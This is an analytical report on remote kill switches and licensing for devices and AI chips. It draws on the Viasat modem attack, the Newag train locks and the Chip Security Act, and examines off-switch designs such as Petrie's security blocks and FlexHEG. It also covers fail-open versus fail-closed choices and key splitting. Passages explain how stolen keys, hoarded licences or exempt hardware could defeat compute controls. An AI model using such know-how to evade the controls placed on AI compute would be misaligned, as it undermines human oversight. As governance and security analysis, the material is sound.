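In spring 2022 Russian soldiers took 27 farm machines, worth nearly $5 million, from a Deere dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. CNN reported that some travelled more than 1,100 km to Chechnya, where the thieves found that somebody had locked them remotely. The lock did not bring the machines back, and the thieves could still sell the parts. The same command would also stop a machine that a farmer had paid for.

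A car dealer in Austin had fitted immobilisers so it could disable the cars of customers who missed payments. Wired reported that a man the dealer had laid off logged in with a colleague's password, disabled more than 100 cars and set off horns. The dealer at first blamed mechanical faults.

The Polish trains were locked by code already installed on them, without a remote command. After an independent workshop serviced them for a regional railway, they would not start. The workshop hired three security researchers, who found code that locked a train if it stood still for too long or if its GPS position matched a competitor's workshop. They also found an undocumented button sequence that unlocked it. The manufacturer, Newag, denied installing the locks and sued the researchers. An assessor who looked only for remote commands would have missed this code. A public log would not have revealed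 it either, because a log records which firmware a maker released, not what the firmware does.

In November 2024, solar inverters made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working in the United States and elsewhere. Their screens displayed a message that the owner's country did not permit their use. Deye was in a dispute with its American distributor, Sol-Ark. The affected owners were not party to the contract that led to the shutdown, and had bought their inverters through other sellers.

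In 2025 Ruter, Oslo's public transport authority, tested whether a foreign maker could switch off its buses remotely. It drove a Chinese Yutong bus and a Dutch VDL bus into a mine to isolate them from outside signals. Ruter found that Yutong could reach its bus's battery and power controls through a mobile connection meant for updates and diagnostics, and could in theory stop the bus. The VDL bus could not receive updates remotely. Ruter found no sign that Yutong had misused its access. It planned to delay incoming signals so its staff could inspect updates before they reached a bus.

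### The attack on Viasat's modems

On 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, an intruder disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems across Europe. They used KA-SAT, a satellite internet network owned by the American company Viasat. A subsidiary of the French operator Eutelsat still ran the affected part on Viasat's behalf. Viasat's own account, published that March, describes these steps:

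1. The intruder got in through a wrongly configured VPN appliance, a device that lets staff connect from outside.
2. From there the intruder moved through the management network to the section that controlled the modems.
3. At about 03:02 UTC, modems in Ukraine began sending a flood of traffic that made it hard for others to stay connected.
4. The intruder then sent genuine management commands to many modems at once. The commands overwrote essential data in the modems' memory.
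5. From about 04:15 UTC, large numbers of modems across Europe disconnected within 45 minutes and did not try to reconnect.

The security company SentinelLabs found a program, which it named AcidRain, that erases a modem's files and storage and then restarts the modem. Viasat said this finding fitted its account that the intruder had used a management command to run the program. Viasat found no sign that anyone had tampered with its normal modem software, so checking that software for a backdoor would not have helped.

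Ruben Santamarta, a security researcher who examined one of the modems, found a management function that appeared to install programs without checking a signature. If so, the modems accepted any command from the right network. Requiring a signature from an offline key would probably have stopped the attack.

The damage spread beyond Ukraine. The German manufacturer Enercon lost its remote connection to about 5,800 wind turbines in central Europe, with a total capacity of 11 gigawatts. The turbines kept generating electricity because their own controllers did not depend on the satellite link. But Enercon could no longer monitor or reset them remotely, so a turbine with a fault might have to wait for a technician. Enercon had reconnected most of them by mid-April, almost eight weeks later.

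Viasat said that a factory reset could restore the modems the commands had disabled. It still shipped nearly 30,000 replacements to distributors by the end of March, because most households could not repair a modem that would not connect. Reversing such a command can therefore take weeks, even when the hardware survives.

The attack affected only one partition of the network, so Viasat's aircraft and government customers, who used other partitions on the same satellite, stayed connected. Western governments blamed Russia in May 2022. If the purpose was to disrupt Ukrainian communications, the German turbines lost their link only because they shared a management network with the target.

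### The dispute over AI chips

Some policymakers want a similar power over AI chips, so that a government could disable any smuggled into a banned country. Nvidia rejected the idea in August 2025. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) reported Nvidia's objection that hackers could use such a switch to get into the chip. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* adds that its processors are in medical scanners and air-traffic radar systems, and that kill switches "create single points of failure".

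The Viasat attack supports this argument. The operator had good reasons to have management commands, and an intruder used them against its customers. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in making the argument, because foreign buyers may avoid chips that Washington can switch off. Days before the statement, China's internet regulator had summoned the company over alleged backdoors in a chip designed for the Chinese market.

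The Clipper chip, one of Nvidia's examples, is less relevant here. The US government introduced it in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls while letting officials recover the key. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw that let users lock the government out. Only a 16-bit checksum protected the data that officials needed, so a user could try forgeries until one passed, which took about 65,000 attempts on average. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* also cites Clipper, but describes the flaw as one that let unauthorised people in through the backdoor. Blaze's finding suggests that a governed chip may fail to control its owner, but it is little evidence that strangers could disable the chip.

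The usual reply to Nvidia is that tracking a chip and disabling it are different powers. Someone who steals a tracking key can fake a chip's location, but cannot stop the chip unless it also accepts shutdown commands signed with that key. Recent drafts of the Chip Security Act, the main American bill on tracking exported AI chips, depend on this distinction.

The bill was at first less clear about disabling chips. The text introduced in May 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), required location verification on exported chips within 180 days of enactment. It also directed the Commerce Department to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, which could have included disabling them.

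The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that running the bill's scheme would take ten more government employees and cost $12 million through 2031.

The fullest recent text is from Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which a Michigan congressman offered as an addition to the annual defence bill in June. Within a year of enactment, exported AI chips would need a mechanism that reliably shows whether anyone has illegally diverted them to a country such as China. Any of these could qualify:

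- regular audits or inventories at the customer's site;
- regular statements from a reliable company that it can account for all its chips (the bill calls these attestations, but a company makes them, not a chip);
- timed location checks of the kind described earlier;
- another method that the Commerce Department considers good enough.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* had praised the original bill for letting chipmakers choose the location method. The June text goes further, since a company could comply without adding anything to the chip.

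It leaves out chips inside the United States, chips not meant for data centres, and ordinary central processors. It also drops the study of ways to modify illegally acquired chips. Huizenga also states that nothing in the section directs the Commerce Department to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or to require a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware.

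That wording is weaker than a ban. The text would also let the department require "enhanced" mechanisms after further study, and a future commerce secretary might argue that these could include a way to disable chips. Opponents would point to the exclusion, and a court might have to decide. If Congress wants to rule out a kill switch, it should say that the department may not require one.

The bill is now close to passing. According to Eastland, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott approved its inclusion in the final defence bill on 3 December 2026, the last approval it needed from congressional leaders. People familiar with the talks said the bill had changed little, but negotiators had not yet released the final text, so the exclusions in the June version could still have changed. Congress also had yet to pass the defence bill.

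Nvidia's position on tracking has changed too. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which Nvidia belongs to, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Congressman Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately the company could meet the requirements. Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

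On 30 November Nvidia announced the tracking requirement for foreign neoclouds described earlier. Its Fleet Intelligence tool estimates a chip's location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia says that customers can use the results in US export-control audits and that it will keep inspecting chips at customers' sites. TechRadar notes that the company has not disclosed any penalty for refusing. Three days after the announcement, chief executive Jensen Huang told senators he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026).

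This doesn't contradict Nvidia's opposition to kill switches, but it fits less well with another part of the 2025 statement. Nvidia distinguished phone-finding features from kill switches because those features were optional and under the user's control, whereas Fleet Intelligence is no longer optional for these customers.

Tracking and disabling can also share a channel, as they do on the Yutong bus. Nvidia already signs the firmware for its chips, so it could in principle write a version that disables them. A data-centre operator can test an update and decline to install it. If a tracking rule also required operators to install every update immediately, Nvidia would in effect have a kill switch. A designer can separate the two powers by making the chip accept only a random challenge over the tracking channel, and by giving the tracking key no authority over firmware or shutdown.

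### Limits on a shutdown command

An authority that still wants to disable devices has to decide how much one command can do. For the hypothetical billion-device fleet, one possible set of limits is:

| Command | Devices affected | Approvals | Delay | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow a suspect device | 1 | 1 | None | 24 hours |
| Stop a suspect device | 1 | 2 | 3 days after notice | 30 days, or until a successful appeal |
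| Emergency stop | Up to 10,000 | 5, from different organisations | 1 hour | 24 hours |
| Permanently disable a device | None | Not available | Not available | Not available |

The numbers are only illustrative, but the command that affects the most devices should need the most approvals and expire soonest.

Limiting how many devices a command or key can switch off matters most, because it limits the damage when every other control fails. Suppose the hardware security module signs only commands that name a single device, and at most 1,000 of them a day. An intruder who controlled the server would need more than 2,700 years to switch off the whole fleet of one billion devices. A thief with a copy of the key could ignore the module's limit and, at 10,000 signatures a second, sign a command for every device in about 28 hours. To limit the thief as well, the authority could divide the fleet into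 100 groups, each with its own shutdown key kept in a different place. One stolen key would then expose 10 million devices. Viasat's partitions similarly confined the attack to one group of customers.

Extra approvals help only if the approvers are independent. A second signature would probably have protected the drivers in Austin, where one password was enough to disable their cars. It would have done little for the inverter owners if both signatures had come from managers at Deye, which was a party to the dispute. At least one approver should therefore have no commercial or political interest in the outcome.

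As with updates, the device itself should enforce a delay, so that people have time to notice a forged or mistaken command. Viasat's staff had less than an hour to notice, while also dealing with the flood of traffic. A three-day delay makes little difference for a smuggled chip that has already run for months. But a dangerous AI training run may have to be stopped in less than an hour, and an authority that wants to be able to stop one immediately has to accept that a thief with a stolen key could switch off that key's group of devices just as quickly.

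Owners need to know when somebody has ordered a shutdown. When the Polish railway's trains would not start, its workshop had to hire hackers to find out why. A device should show who gave the order, why, when it takes effect and where to appeal.

Appeals matter because automatic checks are sometimes wrong. If a system checks 100,000 chips once a day and one check in 10,000 wrongly fails, it will flag ten lawfully held chips a day, or 3,650 a year. If smugglers divert 500 chips that year, automatic shutdown would stop about seven lawfully held chips for every smuggled one. Huizenga allows for this problem in tracking by giving companies reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism before they must report a failure. A shutdown scheme needs at least as much caution. An independent body should hear appeals by a fixed deadline, and the device should start working again if the body misses that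 deadline.

Finally, a shutdown should not damage anything. The command should set a marker that a later signed message can clear, and should never erase software, delete keys or blow fuses. The code that receives the later message should be in memory that no remote command can change, so that a stopped device can be restarted without a technician's visit. A shutdown can also cause irreversible harm while leaving the device intact, for example if a car stops on a motorway. Essential functions should therefore keep working without the authority's permission, as the German turbines did. A phone should still make emergency calls, and a car should finish its journey before it stops.

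## Choosing whether hardware stops or keeps running without permission

A shutdown command stops a device because somebody decided to stop it. A device that needs a licence can also stop because the authority's servers are down or a cable is cut. Its designer has to decide in advance whether the device will keep working (fail open) or stop (fail closed) when it cannot check for permission.

Whether a lock opens or stays shut in a power cut depends on which failure would be worse. The electric lock on a fire exit releases so that people aren't trapped, while a bank vault stays shut to prevent theft. Railway signals turn red when the circuit that detects trains loses power, since a stationary train is usually safer than a moving one. But in 1972 a crew stopped a burning train inside Japan's Hokuriku Tunnel, as the rules then required, and 30 people died. The railway later told crews to drive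 burning trains out of tunnels before stopping.

The safe choice therefore depends on which harm the designer fears. A designer worried about a dangerous AI training run will want chips that fail closed (stop without permission), while one worried about hospitals and power stations will want computers that fail open (keep running).

### Why an off-switch has to fail closed

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes how to add licences to existing AI chips through a firmware update. Each licence lets one chip run for a set number of clock cycles. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles, or about 6.8 days of continuous work at 1.7 GHz. After checking its firmware, the chip looks for an unused licence. If it has none, it displays an error and does no computing. Petrie thought a robust version would take about six months to develop,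 but acknowledged it would not withstand every physical attack.

His later design is harder to tamper with but needs new chips. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes scattering thousands of small circuits, which he calls security blocks, across each chip. Each block controls some minor but essential operation, such as part of the circuitry for adding numbers. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would add only about 0.5% to the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100. Every block goes through the same cycle:

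1. When the chip is switched on, the block's allowance is zero.
2. The block generates a nonce, a random number that it uses only once, and the chip's owner passes this to the authority.
3. The authority signs a licence for that nonce and sends it back.
4. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up one unit. At zero, the block halts the operation it controls, and the chip can no longer compute correctly.

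Petrie chose to make chips halt by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded and disconnected from the internet. If chips need a licence to keep running, the authority can stop such a chip by not renewing its licence. *The Closing Window* applies the same default to location checks.

This reasoning is sound for missing chips, but it matters less for chips in a known building. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out that the operator of such a building can cut the power to all of them from one place.

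### When the authority fails

Chips that halt by default are vulnerable to the loss of authority described earlier. Petrie warns that destroying every copy of the licensing key would stop the chips permanently, while stealing it would defeat the off-switch. He adds that chips cut off by a network failure would use up their allowance. He recommends backups in several places, hardware security modules, licences that last for days, and emergency delivery by satellite or on storage devices carried to the site. He also suggests splitting control of the key and using different keys for different batches of chips.

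Losing the key is serious in this design because the manufacturer builds the matching public key into the circuit, where nobody can change it. Petrie's firmware design keeps the regulator's public key in the firmware instead. The chip loads its firmware before it checks for a licence, so even an unlicensed chip should be able to accept an update containing a new regulator key. But this also lets whoever holds the manufacturer's signing key replace the regulator.

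Licences that last for days help with a network failure only if the chip stays on. In the embedded design, switching a chip off resets its allowance to zero. A storm that cut both power and network could therefore leave chips stopped until the network returned, even if they had five days' allowance left when the power failed. Batteries and generators reduce this risk in a data centre, but most homes have neither.

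Under the firmware design, a chip also loses the rest of its current licence when the power goes off, but it can store several unused licences and start the next one without a connection. Petrie warns that owners could hoard licences to keep their chips running after the regulator had stopped issuing them, and suggests that chips prove they have used their old licences before receiving more. A regulator could allow each chip one spare licence, which would let it restart after one power cut but would also let a dishonest owner run it for one extra licence period.

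Restarting many chips at once is also slow, because every block needs its own licence. A data centre with 100,000 chips and 1,000 blocks per chip would need 100 million signatures after a power cut. At 10,000 signatures a second, that would take 2.8 hours.

Putting thousands of blocks on a chip makes the off-switch harder to defeat, but any of them could also stop the chip by mistake. If each of 10,000 blocks had a one-in-a-million chance per year of wrongly halting the chip, about 1% of chips would fail this way each year. Petrie acknowledges that flawed blocks could stop lawful use and expects chipmakers to control the risk as they do for other circuits.

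### The guarantee processor

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different arrangement, called FlexHEG. A tamper-proof enclosure would hold the AI chip and a second, simpler chip, the guarantee processor, which sits between the AI chip and the outside world. The guarantee processor can report on the AI chip's work or enforce rules. To keep the rules current, it could block the AI chip unless the owner regularly installs an update, for example every three months.

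Ansari compares the two designs. The guarantee processor is easier to protect physically because it is in one place, but it is also a single point of failure. Nobody has yet established how much the guarantee processor would slow the chip by handling all its input and output.

If the enclosure detects tampering, it erases the chip's secrets, and the designer can have it destroy the chip by blowing fuses. Petrie and colleagues keep this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. A faulty sensor could still destroy an honest owner's chip, and a later licence would not make it work again.

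A three-month interval gives the authority much longer to recover from an accident than a licence lasting a few days, but a new rule may take three months to reach every chip. FlexHEG lets the authority shorten the interval in a crisis. A designer should set a minimum that no update can change. Otherwise, a thief with the update key could shorten the interval to an hour and then block the next update.

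Isolated data centres also need a way to receive permission. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests a data diode, a link that carries data in only one direction, so licences can come in without secrets getting out. This would not be enough for the embedded blocks, which have to send out about 10 kB of nonces before each renewal. A security officer might reasonably object to sending them, because random numbers are hard to tell from encrypted data.

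### How long a licence should last

The earlier figure of 143 million devices stopping each day applies if the example fleet's devices renew their seven-day licences only at expiry. If every device renews daily, it always has at least six days left. Once renewals fail, no device stops for six days, and then all billion stop during the seventh, at almost 42 million an hour.

Daily renewal therefore gives the authority six days to make repairs, but requires seven times as many signatures. Other combinations work out as follows:

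| Licence length | Renewal | First device stops after | Last device stops after | Signatures a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | Hourly | 23 hours | 1 day | 278,000 |
| 7 days | At expiry | No delay | 7 days | 1,650 |
| 7 days | Daily | 6 days | 7 days | 11,600 |
| 30 days | Weekly | 23 days | 30 days | 1,650 |
| 90 days | Weekly | 83 days | 90 days | 1,650 |

The time until the last device stops in an outage is also the longest that a revoked device can keep running, because neither can renew its licence. If legitimate devices can keep running through a 30-day outage, a smuggled one can run for 30 days after the authority stops renewing its licence. Renewing daily instead of at expiry also lets a revoked device run longer. With seven-day licences, it runs for another six and a half days on average, instead of three and a half.

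Devices should warn their owners as soon as a renewal fails, whichever combination the authority chooses. Otherwise a network fault in one office could go unnoticed until the office's computers stopped.

The designer also has to decide how to measure a licence's duration. A licence that runs out on a fixed date will expire even if the device is switched off. This is a particular problem for emergency equipment, such as the controller of a backup generator used once a year, during a power cut. A licence measured in clock cycles would still be valid, but Petrie and Aarne note that an owner could then save up computing time by secretly leaving chips idle.

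### Restarting after everything has stopped

On 4 October 2021 Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline for about six hours. According to the company, a maintenance command disconnected its data centres from each other, and a faulty checking tool failed to block the command. The servers that direct users to Facebook still worked, but they were built to fail closed, meaning that they withdrew from the internet if they could not reach the data centres.

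Engineers could not repair the fault remotely because their access and many of their tools depended on the same network. The company had to send people to the data centres, where security measures against intruders slowed them down. It then brought its services back gradually, because a sudden jump in electricity use could have caused further failures.

Grid operators plan for this problem. Most large power stations need electricity for their pumps and controls before they can generate any, so operators pay a few stations, often hydroelectric ones, to be ready to start without outside power. These stations then supply power to start others, and the operators reconnect customers in steps to avoid overloading the grid. After Spain and Portugal lost power around midday on 28 April 2025, Spain's high-voltage network was not fully restored until about four the next morning, despite help from France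 and Morocco. During the outage, mobile networks failed in many places as their batteries ran down.

The example fleet would be harder to restart if its devices failed closed, stopping when they had no valid licence. The routers that carry licence requests would have stopped, along with the grid's control computers and the repair crews' phones and cars. Even with a working network, an authority with servers sized for 1,650 signatures a second would need a week to issue a billion licences.

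The authority should therefore keep some servers, routers and radios that run without licences, to serve the same purpose as those hydroelectric stations, and enough signing capacity to restart the fleet in hours. It should decide in advance which devices come back first, probably those that run the grid and the telephone network. It should also practise the restart without its normal network and offices, since Facebook's outage showed how easily a repair tool can depend on the thing it is meant to repair. Unlicensed equipment would attract anyone trying to evade the rules, so the set should be small and of little use for AI.

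### Compromises and the holes they open

A device without a licence could slow down instead of stopping. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues that a complete shutdown is too drastic, because some threats don't require one and it would disrupt other work on the same system. But 100,000 AI chips running at 1% of normal speed could still do roughly the work of 1,000 at full speed. The same limit would make a phone almost useless, since a task that normally takes half a second would take 50 seconds.

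A grace period lets a device keep working for some time after its licence expires. A seven-day licence with seven days' grace gives a smuggler the same 14 days as a 14-day licence. It is still better for honest owners, because the device can warn them throughout the second week.

Another option is to let unlicensed devices do only certain kinds of work. Petrie and colleagues call this a baseline ruleset and compare it to a bill of rights, because the authority cannot take it away. It might permit small groups of chips with slow outside connections, or particular programs that the authority has signed as safe. But if nobody can revoke the baseline, nobody can reliably fix it either. If a permitted program later turned out to be dangerous, owners could refuse the correction and keep running it.

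Exempting medical and power equipment from shutdown protects the most obvious victims, but somebody has to list everything that needs an exemption. During the Texas freeze of February 2021, electricity companies cut power to gas wells and processing plants that nobody had registered as critical. This reduced the gas supply to power stations, which made the electricity shortage worse. A hospital similarly needs far more than its medical devices, including ordinary routers, phones and lifts.

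Exemptions also create a market in exempt hardware. Nvidia says medical scanners use its processors, so smugglers would want AI chips that carry a scanner's exemption. The authority could reduce this risk by exempting a chip only while it runs the scanner maker's signed software.

An emergency key could extend every licence when the normal key is lost. People must be able to reach it in a crisis, but the more people who can, the more likely it is to leak. American airport security staff, for example, use master keys to open travellers' luggage locks. In 2014 the Washington Post published a photograph of a set of these keys, and by 2015 people were making working copies with 3D printers.

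Devices can limit the damage from a stolen emergency key by accepting it only once a year, for 30 days. A thief could then keep an unlicensed device running for only about 8% of the time. But if the authority needed 40 days to recover, devices would still stop for the last ten unless they had ordinary licences left.

### Data-centre AI chips

The case for failing closed is strongest when a chip has been smuggled to a place that inspectors cannot visit. A chip that fails open will keep working there until it wears out, after about three years, while one that fails closed with a 30-day licence will work for at most a month, or about 3% of that time. The authority can therefore issue licences that give lawful owners weeks to get through an outage and still make smuggling unprofitable.

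An honest data centre is also relatively easy to keep supplied with licences. It has technical staff, backup power and perhaps a regulator's contact number, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that licences can be delivered physically.

One argument for letting chips fail open, meaning they keep running without permission, is that many of them answer requests from hospitals, banks and other customers who need uninterrupted service, although a training run can resume after an interruption. If chips stopped without permission, losing the licensing key could also destroy the investment in them, which would be $30 billion for a million chips at an illustrative $30,000 each. According to Ansari, the main objection to chips that stop is political, because many states would not accept one authority's power to disable their chips.

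Inspectors who can visit the building may not need chips that enforce rules. A chip that only reports on its work can fail open, because the regulator can investigate when a report is missing. Baker and colleagues advise caution about verification tools that can also enforce rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

On balance, failing closed is reasonable for AI chips exported to places where inspection is unreliable, provided licences last at least a month and a lost key can be replaced. It is a poor way to stop a dangerous training run quickly, because licences would have to expire within hours and every short outage would then cause a shutdown. If the authority can reach the building, it should cut the power instead.

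### Every other device

Owners of phones and home computers that fail open can also escape the rules by staying offline. If people learned to train dangerous AI on ordinary hardware, a regulator might want those devices to fail closed for the same reason it would want AI chips to.

However, the authority would gain much less from it. Petrie and colleagues call restrictions on small-scale computing largely futile, because determined people can always find some unrestricted hardware. Billions of older devices without licence checks would remain in use, and anyone planning to break the rules could buy one.

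The harm would be much greater. Most owners of phones, cars and routers have no technical staff, and nobody could carry storage devices to a billion addresses. The devices also depend on each other, so if one kind fails, people may be unable to repair another.

Ordinary devices should therefore fail open. If the authority needs to restrict a particular use, such as joining thousands of devices into one large AI system, that feature alone can fail closed. A home computer that lost contact with the authority couldn't join such a system, but its owner could still use it to write letters, call a doctor or look up how to reconnect it.

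## Dividing trust between key holders, suppliers and designs

A device that fails open keeps working when the authority stops responding, but someone who steals the signing key can still order it to stop. The authority can reduce that risk by splitting the key between several holders, or by giving different groups of devices different keys or designs. Both methods work only if the holders, keys or designs fail independently, and engineers have argued for decades about how often that happens.

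### The monoculture argument

Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003), in *CyberInsecurity*, argued that Microsoft's dominance had made the world's computers dangerously alike. Their case rests on four premises:

1. Most computers run the same software.
2. They therefore have the same flaws, so one attack works on all of them. Schneier (2010), in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, compares this to the Irish potato famine, when one disease struck a crop of genetically identical plants.
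3. The computers are connected, so one failure can set off others.
4. The more a country depends on computers, the more it suffers when they fail.

A shared root of trust is an even clearer case than Windows, because someone who steals the signing key needs neither a software flaw nor a virus that spreads between machines.

Critics of the Microsoft argument replied that diversity is expensive. InternetNews' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing* quotes the analyst Michael Gartenberg, who said a mixture of operating systems would still have security problems and would cost more. Florian Weimer, writing on a security mailing list in 2003, wanted companies to spend enough on protecting a uniform system before paying for the staff that a mixed one needs. Many companies had ignored the defences they already had.

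A mixture also gives defenders more code to look after. A company with three operating systems has three sets of updates to test, and an intruder who needs only one way in can choose the worst-protected system.

Buying from two rival companies doesn't protect a customer from a faulty library that both products contain. According to Slashdot, Geer shifted his warning in 2014 from Windows to widely reused components such as OpenSSL, an encryption library in which researchers had just found the Heartbleed flaw.

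Memex's *The monoculture debate* quotes the computer scientist Ed Felten, who thought Geer relied too heavily on biology when debating a Microsoft executive. The comparison with biology is weakest for evasion, because potato blight infects whatever plants it reaches, while a company that wants to escape the rules can study every chip on the market and buy the least secure one.

### Programs written separately

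Engineers had already tried a form of this idea inside single machines. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the computer runs all the versions and uses the answer that most of them give. If each of three versions fails once in 1,000 cases and the failures are independent, two or more will fail on the same case about three times in a million.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor, and told them not to discuss it. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million test cases and compared the results with those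 of a reference program.

The programs were good individually. Six never failed, and even the worst was right in 99% of cases. If the failures had been independent, the expected number of cases in which two or more programs failed would have been

1,000,000 × (1 − *P*0 − *P*1)

where *P*0 is the chance that no program fails on a given case and *P*1 is the chance that exactly one does. This comes to 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The actual number was 1,255, and in two cases eight programs failed together.

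About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Others remembered that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 0 degrees, but forgot that they also do at 180. Students at both universities made the same mistakes, and so did the most experienced real-time programmer in the group.

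Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. The original paper claimed only that the method may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that it never works.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. It used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the initial tests. Two or more programs failed together in 429 cases out of a million, compared with 115 expected. Most of the shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. To find the smallest circle containing three points, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), that circle has a radius of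 13, although one with a radius of 5 is big enough.

Ron and colleagues still found that voting reduced failures, from an average of 387 per million for a single program to 131 per million across every possible group of three. AI systems also make extra versions cheap to write, which weakens the objection about cost, though somebody still has to test and maintain them.

But these experiments used random inputs, while an attacker searches for an input that makes the program fail. For security, whether such an input exists matters more than how often it turns up by chance. In the experiments, 44% of the single programs failed at least once, compared with 32% of the groups of three. Voting helped much less by this measure than by the averages.

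A designer could still use the method for the code that checks licences, which is short and critical. Reviewers should look for mistakes that several programmers would make, such as misreading the rule on expiry dates, because a vote won't correct those.

### Different operating systems and scrambled code

Products from competing companies might differ more than programs written from one specification. Garcia, Bessani and colleagues (2013), in *Analysis of OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance*, compared 2,270 flaws reported in 11 operating systems between 1994 and 2011. Some of their pairs were:

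| Pair | Flaws in the first | Flaws in the second | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows Server 2003 and 2008 | 560 | 334 | 282 |
| Debian and Red Hat (both Linux) | 213 | 444 | 66 |
| OpenBSD and FreeBSD | 153 | 279 | 57 |
| OpenBSD and Windows Server 2003 | 153 | 560 | 2 |
| NetBSD and Ubuntu | 143 | 90 | 0 |

Unrelated operating systems shared very few flaws, but 84% of the flaws in Windows Server 2008 were also in its predecessor. One flaw in the handling of internet connections affected six of the 11 systems. These counts are rough because the database may omit some affected systems, and a shared flaw may need a different attack on each.

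Accidental failures can overlap more. The survey *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (2014) cites tests of Unix-like systems in which even the two most different had a 9.7% exposure to common-mode failure when handling requests from programs.

Software can also create variety automatically. Microsoft announced in 2006 that it would add code scrambling to Windows Vista, and Geer claimed "total vindication", according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). One common method loads parts of a program at random places in memory, so an attack that relies on a fixed address usually fails. If each device in the hypothetical billion-device fleet chose randomly among 256 places, one attempt per device would succeed on about 3.9 million devices.

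Scrambling does not protect against a mistake in the rules. A licence check that wrongly accepts expired licences will do so wherever it is in memory. If the maker scrambles each device's copy of a program differently before installing it, every device will have a different software fingerprint, and a regulator checking attestations will need a billion approved fingerprints instead of one.

### Splitting one key between five holders

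A threshold signature needs a set number of separate key holders to cooperate. In a three-of-five scheme, any three holders can sign, but two cannot work out the key even if they combine their shares of it.

Suppose the private key is 6 and all the arithmetic uses remainders after division by 17. (A real key would have hundreds of bits.) The holders hide the key in a formula whose other two numbers are random, here both 1:

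*f*(*x*) = 6 + *x* + *x*² mod 17

Holder 1 gets *f*(1), holder 2 gets *f*(2) and so on, which makes the five shares 8, 12, 1, 9 and 2. The key is *f*(0). Two shares fit every possible key equally well, but three shares determine the formula. For holders 1, 2 and 3:

*f*(0) = 3*f*(1) − 3*f*(2) + *f*(3) = 24 − 36 + 1 = −11, which is 6 mod 17

If the holders did this calculation to sign a message, one computer would briefly contain the whole key. Some signature schemes let them avoid that. In a Schnorr signature, the signer calculates

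*s* = *r* + *c*·*sk*

where *r* is a fresh secret number and *c* is a number that anyone can calculate from the message and the public part of the signature. Each holder can calculate a piece of *s* separately. Holder 1 supplies *r*1 + 3*c*·*f*(1), holder 2 supplies *r*2 − 3*c*·*f*(2), and holder 3 supplies *r*3 + *c*·*f*(3). The pieces add up to an ordinary signature, so the device needs only one public key and doesn't have to know that the key is split. The holders can also create their shares jointly, so that nobody ever has the complete key.

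Suppose thieves have a 1% chance each year of stealing any one holder's share, and each holder has a 5% chance of being unreachable at any given moment. If these events are independent, the number of signatures required has the following effect:

| Holders needed | Chance of a stolen authority in a year | Chance that nobody can sign at a given moment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 4.9% | 1 in 3.2 million |
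| 2 of 5 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 33,000 |
| 3 of 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 860 |
| 4 of 5 | 1 in 20 million | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 22.6% |

A single holder with the whole key would have a 1% chance of theft and a 5% chance of being unreachable, so requiring three of five holders lowers both risks.

However, the holders may share a weakness. They might all use the same model of hardware security module, employ the same contractor or be subject to the same court. If such a weakness has a 0.1% yearly chance of exposing all five shares, the chance of a stolen authority under three-of-five rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000. Requiring four signatures would leave that chance almost unchanged and make it 20 times more likely that nobody can sign. The authority should spend its money on making the holders different. For example, their computers could run unrelated operating systems,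 since Garcia and colleagues found pairs of operating systems with no reported flaws in common.

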